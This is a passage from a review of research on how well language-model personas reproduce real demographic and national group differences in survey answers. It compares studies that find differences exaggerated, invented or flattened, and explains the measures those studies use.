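In the main test, GPT-4 understated the differences between Americans and Koreans by nearly half, with an average of 0.69 points compared with 1.27 among real people. Niszczota and colleagues also report Cohen's *d*, which divides each difference by the spread of scores, and it is larger in the simulation for four of the five traits. For conscientiousness it is 1.10 instead of 0.56, because the simulated people varied less than half as much as real ones. GPT-4 also scored both nationalities too high, Americans by 1.11 points on average and Koreans by 1.70. The researchers suspect that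 human feedback during training pushed the model toward answers that sound desirable.

Getting all five directions right is also weaker evidence than it seems. Since Koreans scored lower on everything, a model that gave Koreans lower scores on every trait would get all five right even if it had no information about particular traits. In Cronbach's terms, such a model would show differential elevation without differential accuracy. The better test is whether the traits with larger real differences also have larger simulated ones. In the main test the correlation between the two is 0.44, which could easily be chance with only five traits. When both personas answered in English, the correlation was −0.49, and GPT-4's largest difference was in extraversion, where the real difference is smallest. When both answered in Korean, the difference in agreeableness reversed. Some of the success in the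 main test therefore came from the language of the questionnaire rather than from the persona.

The human benchmark is uncertain too. The two human studies differ by 0.99 standard deviations on openness, but in Kajonius and Mac Giolla's survey of 22 countries, Americans and South Koreans differed by only 0.08. GPT-4's small difference in openness may therefore be closer to the truth than it appears in the table.

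### Whether the model was repeating a stereotype

Niszczota and colleagues thought it unlikely that GPT-4 had merely imitated national stereotypes, because these are among the least accurate stereotypes. They cite Terracciano and colleagues' finding that beliefs about national character don't match measured personality, and a review by Jussim and colleagues in which only 17% of 141 correlations from convenience samples exceeded 0.30. If the stereotypes are inaccurate and GPT-4's portrayals are accurate, the model must have learned from something else, perhaps from how Americans and Koreans describe themselves and behave in its training text.

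The argument is reasonable, but it relies on national stereotypes being wrong on average. They could still be right about Americans and Koreans, and the researchers didn't measure what people believe about either group. The English-language results look rather like the stereotype of East Asians as quiet. But a stereotype of Koreans as hard-working would have raised their conscientiousness scores, and GPT-4 lowered them in every version of the test.

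The researchers also propose testing models on gender differences in personality across cultures, because people's beliefs about these are much more accurate than their beliefs about national character. If models rely on stereotypes, they should be more accurate there too. A direct test would score people and models on the same groups and traits against the same criterion. In *Can LLMs Express Personality Across Cultures?*, Dey, Khanter and colleagues (2025) compared three models' simulated personalities for six countries with human data. The match was better when the questions described everyday local situations than when they came from standard questionnaires. But they did not compare the results with people's beliefs about those countries, as a direct test would require.

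Some results already fit the prediction. The models in *When Synthetic Users Fail* matched a simple lookup table on American attitudes but did much worse than it on the World Values Survey. However, models would probably show the same pattern if they learned from behaviour, because people write most about the groups they know best. Cases where the stereotype doesn't match the measured difference would be more informative. American politics is one such case, and the models that Jeoung and colleagues tested on it erred in the same direction as people, but by more.

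### Asking for the whole distribution

The studies so far mostly had the model answer as one person at a time. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) compared three ways of getting a group's answers from a model: reading the probability it gave each answer option, having it write a sequence of 30 answers, and asking it to state the percentage of the group that would choose each option. The questions came from American and international opinion surveys and a new survey about books.

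They scored each method by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the real and simulated shares. If the real shares are 50%, 30% and 20% and the model gives 70%, 20% and 10%, the distance is (20 + 10 + 10)/2 = 20 points, or 0.20. The distance is the fraction of simulated answers that would have to change to match the real shares.

GPT-4 scored 0.229 when it stated percentages, 0.278 when it wrote out 30 answers and 0.550 when the researchers used its probabilities. Spreading the answers evenly over all the options would have scored 0.363, so GPT-4 looked better than a model that knew nothing under the first two methods and worse under the third. An experiment with a biased coin helps explain the difference. Even when the prompt stated the chance of heads, the models' next-word probabilities did not match it, but their stated percentages and sequences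 of flips came much closer.

Meister and colleagues use the term "knowledge-to-simulation gap" for the difference in accuracy between stating a distribution and sampling from it. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus had the largest gap, with its sequences 44% further from the true distribution than its stated percentages. Part of the gap is unavoidable, since even 30 random draws from the true distribution would be off by 0.115 on average.

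These scores have two limitations as evidence of group knowledge. They average over prompts that gave only a persona and prompts that also included the group's real answers to five similar questions. They also measure fit to one group at a time, so a model can score well without reproducing the differences between groups.

### Training on survey answers

Ordinary text seldom links an opinion explicitly to the group that holds it, but a poll does so for every question. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) therefore trained models on SubPOP, a large collection of polls. It evaluated them by Wasserstein distance, which measures how far answers would have to move along the scale to turn the simulated distribution into the real one. The training reduced this distance by 32 to 46% compared with the best methods that didn't use such training.

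Training a model on a narrow set of groups can move the error to other groups. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* reports an experiment that took the five personas the Polish model Bielik simulated worst and trained it on survey answers from matching real people. The misfit fell by 16.8%, and all five personas improved. But the worst-simulated personas, previously American, were now elderly and Chinese, and included none of the original five.

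### Richer descriptions

A researcher can tell the model more about each respondent instead of changing the model. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2026) builds personas from five facts about each participant in four American and German surveys. It compares several ways of choosing the five facts and tests six models on 20 questions per survey, half on which the public was divided and half on which most people agreed.

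Models came closer to the public's answers with personas than without them, regardless of how the researchers chose the facts. Personas worked best on the divisive questions. Without personas, the models did better on the questions where nearly everyone agreed, perhaps because a model's default answer tends to be the majority's. Personas built from the five facts that correlated most strongly with the target question in the survey data did best, ahead of those built from facts the model chose itself. Fröhling and colleagues take this as a first indication that attributes and answers are related in models much as they are in people. But their score compares only the overall distributions of answers, so it can't show whether the right personas gave the right answers.

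Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) compared simulations with individual people in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. In the study, 1,052 American adults each spoke to an AI interviewer for about two hours, filled in surveys and repeated the main measures two weeks later. In the newest version, from November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 simulated each participant using different amounts of information. The table shows how often the model's answers matched the participants' answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey.

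| Basis of the prediction | Correct |
|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The participants' own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Given demographics, the model was about one percentage point more accurate than guessing the most common answer. It could still know a lot about groups, because there was little accuracy to gain. A smaller model that the researchers trained on other participants' answers, also using only demographics, reached 62.2%. On most of these questions, even someone who knew the groups well could predict little about a person's answer from that person's demographics.

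More information about each person also reduced caricature. The average correlation between ideology and other attitudes was 0.26 among the participants, 0.57 in the demographic simulations and 0.38 in those with interviews and survey answers. The richer simulations agreed with the person more often than with a prediction from the person's demographics. Simulations based on a short self-written description still leaned toward the demographic prediction by 15.6 points.

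These gains don't show that the model has better knowledge of groups. Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews directly stated the answers to about 10% of the questions and gave a basis for inferring another 40%. The model relied less on what Republicans or women tend to say because it had a record of what each person had said. The extra information did not help it predict choices in economic games played for real money.

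### Whether the models had already seen the answers

Most of these surveys are public, and researchers and journalists have published their results for decades. A model could have learned from these reports that Koreans score lower on openness or that most Democrats favour a certain policy. Memorised results are still accurate information about a group, but they don't help in simulating answers to questions nobody has asked yet, which are the ones people most want to simulate.

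Argyle and colleagues could partly check for leakage of results into the training text, because GPT-3's training text ended in 2019. The model predicted individual votes in the 2020 election at least as well as votes in earlier ones. Its training text could not have included the 2020 results, but Donald Trump had also run in 2016, so the model could have relied on voting patterns from that election. Fröhling and colleagues consider leakage practically impossible for two of their surveys, from 2023 and 2024, and highly unlikely for their World Values Survey data from 2017 and 2018. This seems right for the individual answers in the newer surveys. But general social surveys repeat many questions over the years, so the training text may include results from earlier rounds, and the World Values Survey data are old enough for it to include their published totals.

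New questions are a better test. For the book survey, Meister and colleagues asked 346 people how likely they were to read various books after seeing a summary. Models matched groups' book preferences less well than the groups' political and cultural views. The models may have memorized published polls on politics, or party affiliation may predict taste in books less well. Results from market research are more encouraging. *Answering the persona, not the person* describes a method that turns a model's free-text reactions to personal-care products into ratings. Across 57 company surveys, which were probably not public, the method ranked products about 90% as reliably as a repeat survey of people would. This is good evidence that models can answer new questions, but it concerns differences between products rather than between groups.

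### Comparing a model with a few real people

Even if memorisation isn't the explanation, a model may be less accurate than a very small survey. Ivetta, Moradbakhti and Calvo (2025), in *Synthetic social data*, had six models answer 15 World Values Survey questions as people from Argentina, China, the United Kingdom and the United States. They drew real respondents at random and checked whether the respondents' average answer or the model's was closer to the population average. One respondent was closer than the model in 47.5% of cases, two in 60.8%, 16 in more than 86% and 128 in 97.6%.

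From these figures one can estimate how large the models' errors were. If answers follow a normal curve and a model's average is off by *e* standard deviations, the average of *N* random respondents will be closer with probability

2Φ(*e*√*N*) − 1

If the models' error were 0.6 standard deviations, one respondent would win 45% of the time and two would win 60%, close to what Ivetta and colleagues found. By Jussim's cut-offs, an error of that size counts as inaccurate. But with that same error, 16 respondents would win 98% of the time. They won less often, so the models' error must have been much smaller on some questions.

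This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to replace a survey with a model, but it concerns the level of the answers, not the differences between groups. GPT-4's Korean personas show how much accuracy can differ between the two. Their scores were so inflated that, by the same formula, the average of just two real Koreans would have been closer to the Korean average about two times in three. But if two countries differ by half a standard deviation, a sample of two people from each would get the direction of the difference right only about 70% of the time, and reaching 95% takes about 22 people from each.

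## The case that personas reflect neither

Two personas can also give different answers for reasons unrelated to the groups they represent. Some of the evidence for caricature suggests this, because many of the inflated gaps found alongside the variance-explained index were between the wrong groups.

A model given a persona can invent a difference between groups that real people don't show, or lose one that they do. Both errors are harder to correct than exaggeration, because rescaling can't restore a lost difference or remove an invented one without also shrinking the real ones.

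### Predicting what groups see in inkblots

Zhao and colleagues' experiment with inkblots and abstract paintings is the clearest test of whether models invent differences between groups, because a model could have read little about what Republicans or introverts see in such pictures.

The researchers used four inkblots and eight paintings, and divided people into two groups in five different ways. In the first-order task, 300 participants each looked at four pictures and named three objects, three concepts and a feeling that came to mind. For each of the five divisions, another 300 people looked at two pictures and predicted what members of both groups would name. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Meta's Llama-3.2-11B did both tasks, with a persona (such as "You are a Republican") for the first-order task and without one for the predictions.

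To measure how distinct the groups were, the researchers showed each list of words to both models and had them guess which of the two groups it came from. Guessing at random would be right 50% of the time. If both groups contribute the same number of lists, then

overlap between the groups ≤ 2 × (1 − accuracy)

so an accuracy of 95% means that the groups share at most 10% of their answers. The table shows the percentage of correct guesses, averaged over the two models that did the guessing.

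| Division | People, own answers | People, predictions | GPT-4o mini, persona answers | GPT-4o mini, predictions | Llama, persona answers | Llama, predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican or Democrat | 48 | 61 | 52 | 87 | 61 | 75 |
| Woman or man | 51 | 69 | 51 | 78 | 58 | 85 |
| Extrovert or introvert | 57 | 78 | 80 | 100 | 82 | 96 |
| City or country person | 50 | 71 | 54 | 95 | 71 | 95 |
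| Morning or night person | 51 | 75 | 62 | 88 | 63 | 83 |

Guesses based on people's own answers were close to chance. Before averaging, accuracies ranged from 57 to 79% for people's predictions and from 71 to 99.9% for the models' predictions, with 11 of the 20 model accuracies above 90%. Some persona answers also differed more than they should have. Extroverted and introverted personas were fairly easy to tell apart, while real extroverts and introverts were not.

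Exaggeration, in Allport's sense, starts from a real difference. Zhao and colleagues chose the term "stereotype hallucination" because the models' predictions seemed to have no such basis. They placed all the answers on a map where lists with similar meanings lie close together. People's predictions lay near the answers people had given for themselves, while GPT-4o mini's fell in other parts of the map and often formed tight, separate clusters.

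People's own answers barely differed between groups, so people, like models, predicted differences that hardly exist. In this respect, people and models differ only in degree. The case for a separate term therefore depends on what the predictions contain, and the map is fairly rough evidence of that because it reduces the meaning of each list to two dimensions.

A bigger concern is that a model guessing "Democrat" from a list of words is using its own stereotype of Democrats, so it will easily recognise stereotyped lists but may miss real differences that fit no stereotype. However, neither model had much of an advantage with its own predictions. GPT-4o mini guessed better than Llama by 5 to 8 percentage points on average, whether the predictions came from people, from Llama or from itself. The researchers also compared the wording of the lists directly, without any guessing, and again found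 little difference between the groups' own answers, which makes it less likely that the guessing models missed a large real difference.

The instructions may also have encouraged stereotyping. Zhao and colleagues falsely told everyone who made predictions, including the models, that research had found significant differences between the two groups. A model trained to follow instructions may have treated the statement as a request for differences, so the gap between models and people could be smaller without it.

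The researchers put a participant's answers to three pictures in GPT-4o mini's prompt and had it answer for a fourth. The abstract calls this fine-tuning and reports that models continued to hallucinate stereotypes afterward, but the researchers did not train a model further. The new answers were more varied than the persona answers but still much more alike than people's, and they correctly showed hardly any difference between groups. Since the researchers did this only for first-order answers, the result shows that individual data failed to restore human variety, but not whether such data would make the model's predictions about groups less stereotyped.

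Both models date from 2024 and were small even then, so the percentages may not apply to the models of 2026. But Zhao and colleagues' explanation could apply to newer models. They argue that text mostly records meanings that people have already settled on, such as what each party thinks about taxes. A model can repeat these associations, but when a topic is new it has little relevant text to draw on and falls back on a familiar image of the group. If they are right, success on well-known survey questions is weak evidence of success on new ones.

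### Changing one fact in a profile

A more recent audit, *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026), tested 37 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It used a survey that asked 263 Lithuanian employees 68 questions about workplace change, their engagement and their performance. The models answered the same questions in Lithuanian, using the profiles of 100 of these employees. The researchers then changed one fact in each profile, such as the person's gender, and had the models answer again. They measured the average shift across 12 summary scores, in standard deviations of the human scores.

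Women and men in the survey did not differ significantly on any of the 12 scores. Changing the gender in the profile still shifted the models' answers by 0.06 standard deviations on average, and by up to 0.27 on a single score.

This is weak evidence that the models invented a gender difference. Only 24% of the employees, or about 63 people, were men, so the survey could easily miss a real difference of a quarter of a standard deviation. Reliably detecting a difference of 0.06 standard deviations would take about 4,400 women and as many men. Part of the models' shift is also random. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė divided each average shift by how much the shifts varied between profiles. This ratio averaged 0.17 for gender, compared with about 0.09 from repeating the same prompts, and seven of the 37 models were below that level. Even if the effect is real, the answers of two groups that differ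 by 0.06 standard deviations overlap by about 98%.

The other changes count against the view that personas reflect neither stereotypes nor real groups. Switching a persona between manager and non-manager shifted the answers by 0.49 standard deviations, compared with a real difference of 0.46. Changing education shifted them by 0.33, compared with a real difference of 0.44, though only 15 people in the survey had no more than a secondary education. The comparison is imperfect because real managers may also differ from their colleagues in age or education, while the experiment changed only the role. Still, labels with arbitrary effects seem unlikely to come this close to the real differences.

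The links between attitudes provide better evidence of invention. Psychologists often test whether one attitude affects another through a third, for example whether welcoming change makes employees more engaged and therefore more productive. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė picked seven such chains for which the human data showed no significant effect. The typical model produced a significant effect in two of the seven, with only 100 simulated people. If none of the effects existed, chance would produce about one significant effect in every three such sets of seven. These results concern how a simulated person's attitudes fit together, not how groups differ, but they would mislead a researcher exploring the data just as much.

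### Real differences that shrink or disappear

There is more evidence that models lose real differences. The largest comparison is *Necessary for What?* (Wang, Shan and Ku, November 2026), an audit of what happens when researchers give a model survey respondents' demographic records. It used a 2019 Pew Research Center survey about economic inequality (1,000 Americans, 63 questions) and a 2023 International Social Survey Programme (ISSP) survey about national identity (1,513 Americans, 27 questions).

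For each question, a model received eight of the respondent's answers to other questions. Depending on the condition, the prompt also included the respondent's own profile of 15 demographic facts, included a randomly chosen respondent's profile, or left the profile out. The model then gave a probability for each possible answer. The researchers tested 11 models with downloadable weights on both surveys and three commercial models on the Pew survey.

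They looked only at differences that the human data clearly supported. Two groups had to differ by at least 5 percentage points in how often they chose one side of the answer scale, and the 95% confidence interval had to exclude zero. This left 1,281 differences in the Pew survey and 1,268 in the ISSP survey. For each one, they calculated

ratio = simulated difference / human difference

so that 1 is a perfect match, 0 means that the difference has disappeared, and a negative value means that it has reversed.

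Even with respondents' own profiles, the typical downloadable model produced differences about a fifth as large as the human ones, with a median ratio of 0.21 in both surveys. For 55% of the human differences, the simulated answers showed no clear difference in either direction. The models reversed some of the others.

For example, White respondents were 20 points more likely than Black respondents to say that the federal government should not make reducing economic inequality a priority. Seven of the 11 downloadable models put the two groups within 5 points of each other, even though the prompt stated the respondent's race. A researcher using one of those seven would report that Black and White Americans roughly agree on this question.

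The losses were much greater for opinions than for facts about people's lives. The typical model reproduced 76% of the differences in circumstances, such as savings and debts, but only 22% of those in attitudes, such as what the government is responsible for. The simulated gap between religious groups was typically 63% of the real one for circumstances and zero for attitudes. Differences between ethnic groups on the ISSP questions, which were about national identity and trust, also almost vanished, with a median ratio of 0.01.

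The models did respond to the profiles, as Wang and colleagues showed by assigning profiles at random. For example, Americans with incomes of at least $100,000 were 45 points more likely than those earning $30,000 to $50,000 to own stocks or similar investments outside a retirement account. When the researchers assigned these incomes at random, the simulated answers still differed by 51 points between the two labels. Grouped by people's real incomes, the same answers differed by only 2 points. The label therefore strongly affects answers about money. Wang and colleagues suggest that people's circumstances follow closely from their income, age and education, while attitudes vary widely within every group.

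### Groups that disagree in life but not in simulation

If a model accurately captured group differences, the personas that disagree most would represent the groups that disagree most in real life. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues, 2026) tested this using people's answers to American opinion surveys, their choices in moral dilemmas about whose life to save, and their ratings of how appealing websites look.

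The researchers defined groups by up to four attributes, such as age, education, income and country. They measured how much each pair of groups differed in their answers and selected pairs that disagreed strongly. Models then answered as members of both groups, and the researchers correlated the simulated disagreement with the human disagreement across the pairs.

The correlations ranged from −0.37, for GPT-4o on websites, to 0.30, for Qwen3-8B-Base on the opinion surveys, and 11 of the 16 were negative. Strong disagreement between two groups is therefore a poor guide to how much their personas will disagree. Bhattacharyya and colleagues conclude that personas of groups that differ strongly in life often produce very similar outputs. Low correlations can't establish this on their own, because they would be just as low if the personas differed a great deal but the largest differences were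 between the wrong pairs of groups.

Their measurements inside the models are more direct evidence of similarity. A model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, and the researchers averaged these numbers over each persona's answers, then measured the distances between personas. Adding facts made the personas more alike. In a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, the average distance fell from 14.4 when the persona consisted only of age and gender to 5.9 when it also included education, a decision-making style and a background. But these distances only indirectly measure how different the answers are, and they don't involve any human data.

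### Whether noise or the human data explain the losses

The correlations that Bhattacharyya and colleagues report would be low even for a fairly good model, because they selected pairs of groups that disagree strongly. Among such pairs, the amount of disagreement varies less than it does among all pairs, and this lowers the correlation. If *r* is the correlation across all pairs, and *u* is the spread of human disagreement among the selected pairs divided by its spread among all pairs, the expected correlation is roughly

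*ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

With a true correlation of 0.60 and a quarter of the original spread, the measured correlation would be only 0.18. Chance lowers it further. A group defined by four attributes may contain few people, and small groups can seem to disagree strongly just because their averages are unreliable. No model could predict the disagreement that comes from chance.

Neither problem would normally make a correlation negative, but three of the six models had correlations of about −0.3 on the moral dilemmas. If the researchers used many pairs, this needs another explanation. The results may also contain an error, because two versions of Llama have the same correlation on the opinion surveys to four decimal places.

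Noise is a less plausible explanation for Wang and colleagues' result. Choosing only clear human differences does favour those that chance has enlarged, so even a perfect model would have a typical ratio slightly below 1. To see how much of each difference was predictable, the researchers fitted a regression to other respondents' answers and gave it the same eight answers and profile as the language models. Its median ratio was 0.74 in the Pew survey and 0.55 in the ISSP survey, and it missed only 19% of the differences. The data therefore contained information that the language models failed to use.

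The human data could still be the wrong standard if people's answers misrepresent their groups. But the best-known problem with self-reports, the reference-group effect, makes measured differences between groups too small, so an accurate model would appear to exaggerate them. The age of the Pew data is also unlikely to explain the losses. A model might describe America as it was after 2019, but the losses were just as large in the 2023 survey.

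### Whether better prompts or models would recover them

Some simple changes to the prompt made little difference. Bhattacharyya and colleagues described the same personas in 12 to about 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and the internal distances between personas showed no steady trend with length. Rewording the descriptions also barely changed these distances. In Wang and colleagues' audit, the prompt included eight earlier answers that might have distracted the models from the profile. Seven models that also ran without these answers reproduced about as many group differences.

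The way the audit collected answers is harder to dismiss as an explanation for its results. Wang and colleagues calculated the downloadable models' answers from the probability of each option, the method that worked worst for GPT-4 in Meister and colleagues' comparison. Claude Haiku 5.5 was the only model in the audit that stated percentages instead. It still missed 63% of the differences in the Pew survey, but one small model can't settle whether the method explains the results. The audit also used a single prompt format that listed facts like a form ("Sex: Female"), while Lutz and colleagues got more accurate survey answers from interview formats.

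The choice of model had a large effect, as these results from the audit show.

| | Median ratio, Pew | Differences missed, Pew | Median ratio, ISSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.01 | 65% | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.21 | 54% | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 47% | 0.32 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.64 | 39% | 0.49 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.64 | 41% | – |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.85 | 38% | 0.64 |
| Regression | 0.74 | 18% | 0.55 |

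Much of the flattening seems to come from weak models. The figure of a fifth is the median of 11 models, several of them small or old. In the strongest models, the typical difference was more than half as large as it was among humans, and Gemma 4 31B's was larger than the regression's. Wang and colleagues tested five model families in two sizes, and in all five the larger version reproduced more of the real differences in the Pew survey.

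Yet even these models missed about twice as many of the Pew differences as the regression did. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since the regression had learned from other people's answers to the same question. Gemma's results also show that a median can mislead, because a model whose typical difference is nearly the right size can still miss more than a third of the differences that people show.

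## Why some studies find differences too large and others too small

Two studies from November 2026 tested models from the same OpenAI generation and found opposite errors. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* used GPT-6.1-Sol and two smaller models to simulate American survey respondents, and the simulated gap between Democrats and Republicans was 1.4 to 2.2 times the real one. Two separate samples of real people differed by at most 9% on the same measure. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-6.1 Terra on other group differences, and its typical difference was 0.64 times the human one.

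Both results can be right, because the studies used different measures, compared different groups and put different information in the prompt. Each of these choices can change the size of the error or even its direction, and so can the model's training.

### Variance explained and shares of answers

Several studies measure exaggeration by how much of the variation in answers a group label explains. For two groups of equal size, this share is

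η² = *d*² / (*d*² + 4)

where *d* is the gap between the averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. If the groups are half a standard deviation apart, η² is 0.25/4.25, or about 0.06. Now suppose a model gets both averages exactly right, but its simulated members vary only a third as much as real ones. Then *d* is 1.5 and η² is 2.25/6.25, or 0.36. The label explains six times as much of the variation, although the model hasn't exaggerated the difference between the averages at all.

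Halving the spread within groups raises η², the share of variation that group membership explains, exactly as much as doubling the gap between the groups. The November simulations of Democrats and Republicans also made the members of each party too alike, so party explained up to 7.6 times the real share of the variation even though the gap was at most 2.2 times its real size.

A narrow spread within groups is a less convincing explanation for the most extreme result. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, political views explained up to 67% of the variation in simulated answers about confidence in banks, compared with 1.5% in real answers. If the simulated group averages were right, the spread within groups would have to be less than a tenth of the real one. That is hard to achieve with three answer options, because a group whose average lies between two options must include people who chose different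 ones.

The same study found that gaps between groups were typically two to four times too large. The problem affects these gaps too, because they compare the share of each group that gives a high answer, and that share also depends on the spread. The table shows what happens to two groups half a standard deviation apart when their averages stay the same and their spread falls to a third. The cut-off is the point on the scale above which an answer counts as high.

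| Cut-off | Real shares above it | Real gap | Simulated shares above it | Simulated gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midway between the two averages | 60% and 40% | 20 points | 77% and 23% | 55 points |
| Half a standard deviation above the higher average | 31% and 16% | 15 points | 7% and 0.1% | 7 points |
| One standard deviation above the higher average | 16% and 7% | 9 points | 0.1% and 0% | 0.1 points |

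When a model's simulated group members are too alike, the gap between two groups grows on questions that divide them and shrinks on questions where most people in both groups are on the same side, so the same fault can look like exaggeration or flattening. Wang and colleagues also compare shares, so some of the flattening they found may come from this lack of variation.

Lutz and colleagues found that Llama-3.3-70B came close to the limiting case. In 88% of cases, it put more than 99.9% of the probability on a single answer to a survey question. It was good at identifying a group's majority opinion, but a model like this can't represent minority opinions. If 55% of one group and 45% of another say yes, it gives 100% and 0%. If the real figures are 80% and 60%, it gives 100% for both, and the difference disappears.

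Some findings of exaggeration concern averages, which a narrow spread can't explain. Jeoung and colleagues had models place each party's supporters on a scale, and the models placed them too far apart. More recently, *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) built one chatbot to represent Republicans and another to represent Democrats. It calculated each chatbot's average attitude toward environmentally friendly products from the probabilities the chatbot gave to the answers 1 to 5. Real Republicans averaged 3.73 and real Democrats 4.15, a gap of 0.42. The chatbots averaged 3.08 and 4.58, a gap of 1.49, which is about 3.5 times as large.

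People exaggerated this difference too. Democrats underestimated Republicans' support for green products by 1.49 standard deviations, while the Republican chatbot understated it by 0.61, so a Democrat who believed the chatbot would have ended up with a more accurate estimate, though still too low.

### Party labels and other attributes

The personas in the two November studies contained different facts. In the study where the party gap was exaggerated, they included the respondent's party and ideology. Wang and colleagues' profiles included income, education and religion, but not party or ideology.

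An experiment with GPT-4o mini suggests that the same model can exaggerate or understate group differences on the same measure, depending on how much political information the persona includes. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* built personas from survey respondents and measured how much more warmly each persona felt about its own party than about the other. With all the facts included, the gap was larger than in the survey. The researchers then removed facts from the personas. The gap changed only once they removed the persona's party, and it fell below the survey's figure when they removed still more.

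A likely explanation is that training text links some labels to opinions much more firmly than others. Americans write constantly about what Republicans think of taxes, and seldom about what married people or city dwellers think. Wang and colleagues' results by attribute fit this account. Differences between income groups reached 0.71 of their real size, on a survey largely about money. Fewer than one in ten of the clear income differences in the simulation were in the wrong direction, compared with about a fifth of the age differences and a quarter of the religious differences.

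Party can't be the whole explanation, though. The World Values Survey profiles in *When Synthetic Users Fail* contained no political facts, and the models still exaggerated differences between countries and between levels of education.

Results depend on the question asked and the rest of the persona, as well as on the party label. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) compares how a briefing changes people's opinions with how it changes those of personas. After the same briefing, the personas moved in the wrong direction in 80% of cases on questions about the opposing party, but in only 26% on policy questions. Switching the party label changed the result by 0.38 points when GPT-5.1 played someone with a typical Democrat's demographics, but by only 0.13 when it played someone with a typical Republican's.

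Both errors can occur within a single question. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) compared simulated answers with those of real residents, using hypotheses registered in advance. One question asked how long people kept their windows open. City residents kept them open longer than people in the surrounding county, by 0.41 standard deviations, but the model predicted almost no difference (0.07). It also predicted that Black residents would keep their windows open for much less time than White residents (−0.41), when they actually kept them open slightly longer (0.11). Whether a study found flattening or an invented difference would therefore depend on which of these two comparisons it reported. Overall, the simulation predicted which questions would separate the groups, and in which direction, for three of the four ways of dividing the residents.

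### How the prompt presents the group

A study of misinformation gave an early sign that wording affects the size of a group difference. In *Diverse, but Divisive*, Neumann, Lee and colleagues (2024) asked American crowd workers to rate 160 claims, on a scale from 1 to 6, by how likely they were to harm some demographic groups more than others. They then had GPT-3.5 Turbo rate the same claims as a man and as a woman. One prompt named the gender only at the beginning. The other also ended with an unfinished sentence, beginning "As a woman" or "As a man", that the model had to complete with a number.

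To measure exaggeration, the researchers subtracted the real gap between women's and men's ratings from the simulated gap, ignoring which gender gave the higher ratings and adjusting for how much the ratings varied. For claims about abortion, the excess was 0.24 when the prompt named the gender once and 0.56 when it named it twice. For claims about health and science, where they had expected little disagreement between women and men, the excess was 0.34 and 0.72. Naming the gender twice produced the larger excess for eight of the ten sets of claims. The clear exception was claims about LGBTQ issues, where the excess fell from 0.31 to 0.18.

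Neumann and colleagues suspect that a mention of gender close to the answer makes a gendered stereotype more likely. They didn't test this separately, and the two prompts also differed in other ways, such as where the claim appeared and whether the prompt listed the possible answers. The human ratings were also sparse, as only 27 workers passed the quality checks and women supplied less than a third of the ratings. Averages of a few ratings differ by chance, which enlarges the human gaps and probably makes the exaggeration look smaller than it was.

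Lutz and colleagues tested wording more systematically, with every combination of three role formats and three ways of naming the group. Wording sometimes had a very large effect on free text. When the prompt told OLMo-2-32B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, to "think of" a Hispanic person, the model wrote 98.8% of the self-descriptions in a language other than English. In the interview format, with the group named just as explicitly, it wrote none in another language. The overall rate of about 10% for Hispanic personas is therefore an average over prompts that almost never caused language switching and prompts that almost always did.

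Surnames also made self-descriptions less stereotyped, but this may be partly because models don't always recognise the group. Lutz and colleagues found that some surnames common among Black Americans led models to describe people living in France. A weaker cue should shrink all group differences, which makes answers more accurate when the differences are exaggerated and less accurate when they are already too small. The survey results are consistent with this. In OLMo-2-7B, the model closest to real opinion, the interview format reduced the average distance from each group's real answers from 0.14 to 0.12 when the prompt stated the group in words. With surnames, the distance was 0.14 in every format. Random answers would have given a distance of 0.25.

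Other facts in the prompt can also weaken a cue. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* measured the effect of a single trait in a short prompt and again inside a long profile. In models that had only been pretrained, the trait kept 2 to 10% of its effect in the long profile. Similarly, in Chae and colleagues' simulated surveys, prompts that gave only a country exaggerated the differences between countries, while detailed characters flattened them. But party seems to keep its effect alongside other facts, because the personas that exaggerated the party gap also included age, gender, race and education.

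A respondent's earlier answers are another kind of competing information. In Park and colleagues' study, interviews and survey answers reduced an exaggerated link between ideology and other attitudes. Wang and colleagues' models reproduced about as many group differences with eight earlier answers as without any. Perhaps the labels in those profiles had so little effect on attitudes that there was nothing for the answers to weaken. The answers did carry some information about groups, since the typical model reproduced 23% of the differences in the Pew survey with the answers but no profile, compared with 42% with both.

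In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, asking for probabilities instead of a single answer brought the models much closer to the overall distribution of opinion but had no consistent effect on group differences. The stereotyping index, which measures the extra variation that group labels explain, rose from 8.1 to 10.4 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the American questions, but fell from 13.6 to 5.4 for Llama 3.3 70B on the World Values Survey. Asking for probabilities may still be a better way to find the order of groups. *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026) cites exploratory analyses by Doudkin in which models got the general level of the answers wrong but ranked some demographic groups correctly, mainly when they gave probabilities.

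### What training does to persona effects

*How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (September 2026) compared seven base models, which have had only their initial training on text, with versions that developers had trained further as assistants. All had 7 to 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

They measured persona effects in log odds. Each question had two possible answers, A and B, and for a given persona

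log odds = ln(probability of A / probability of B)

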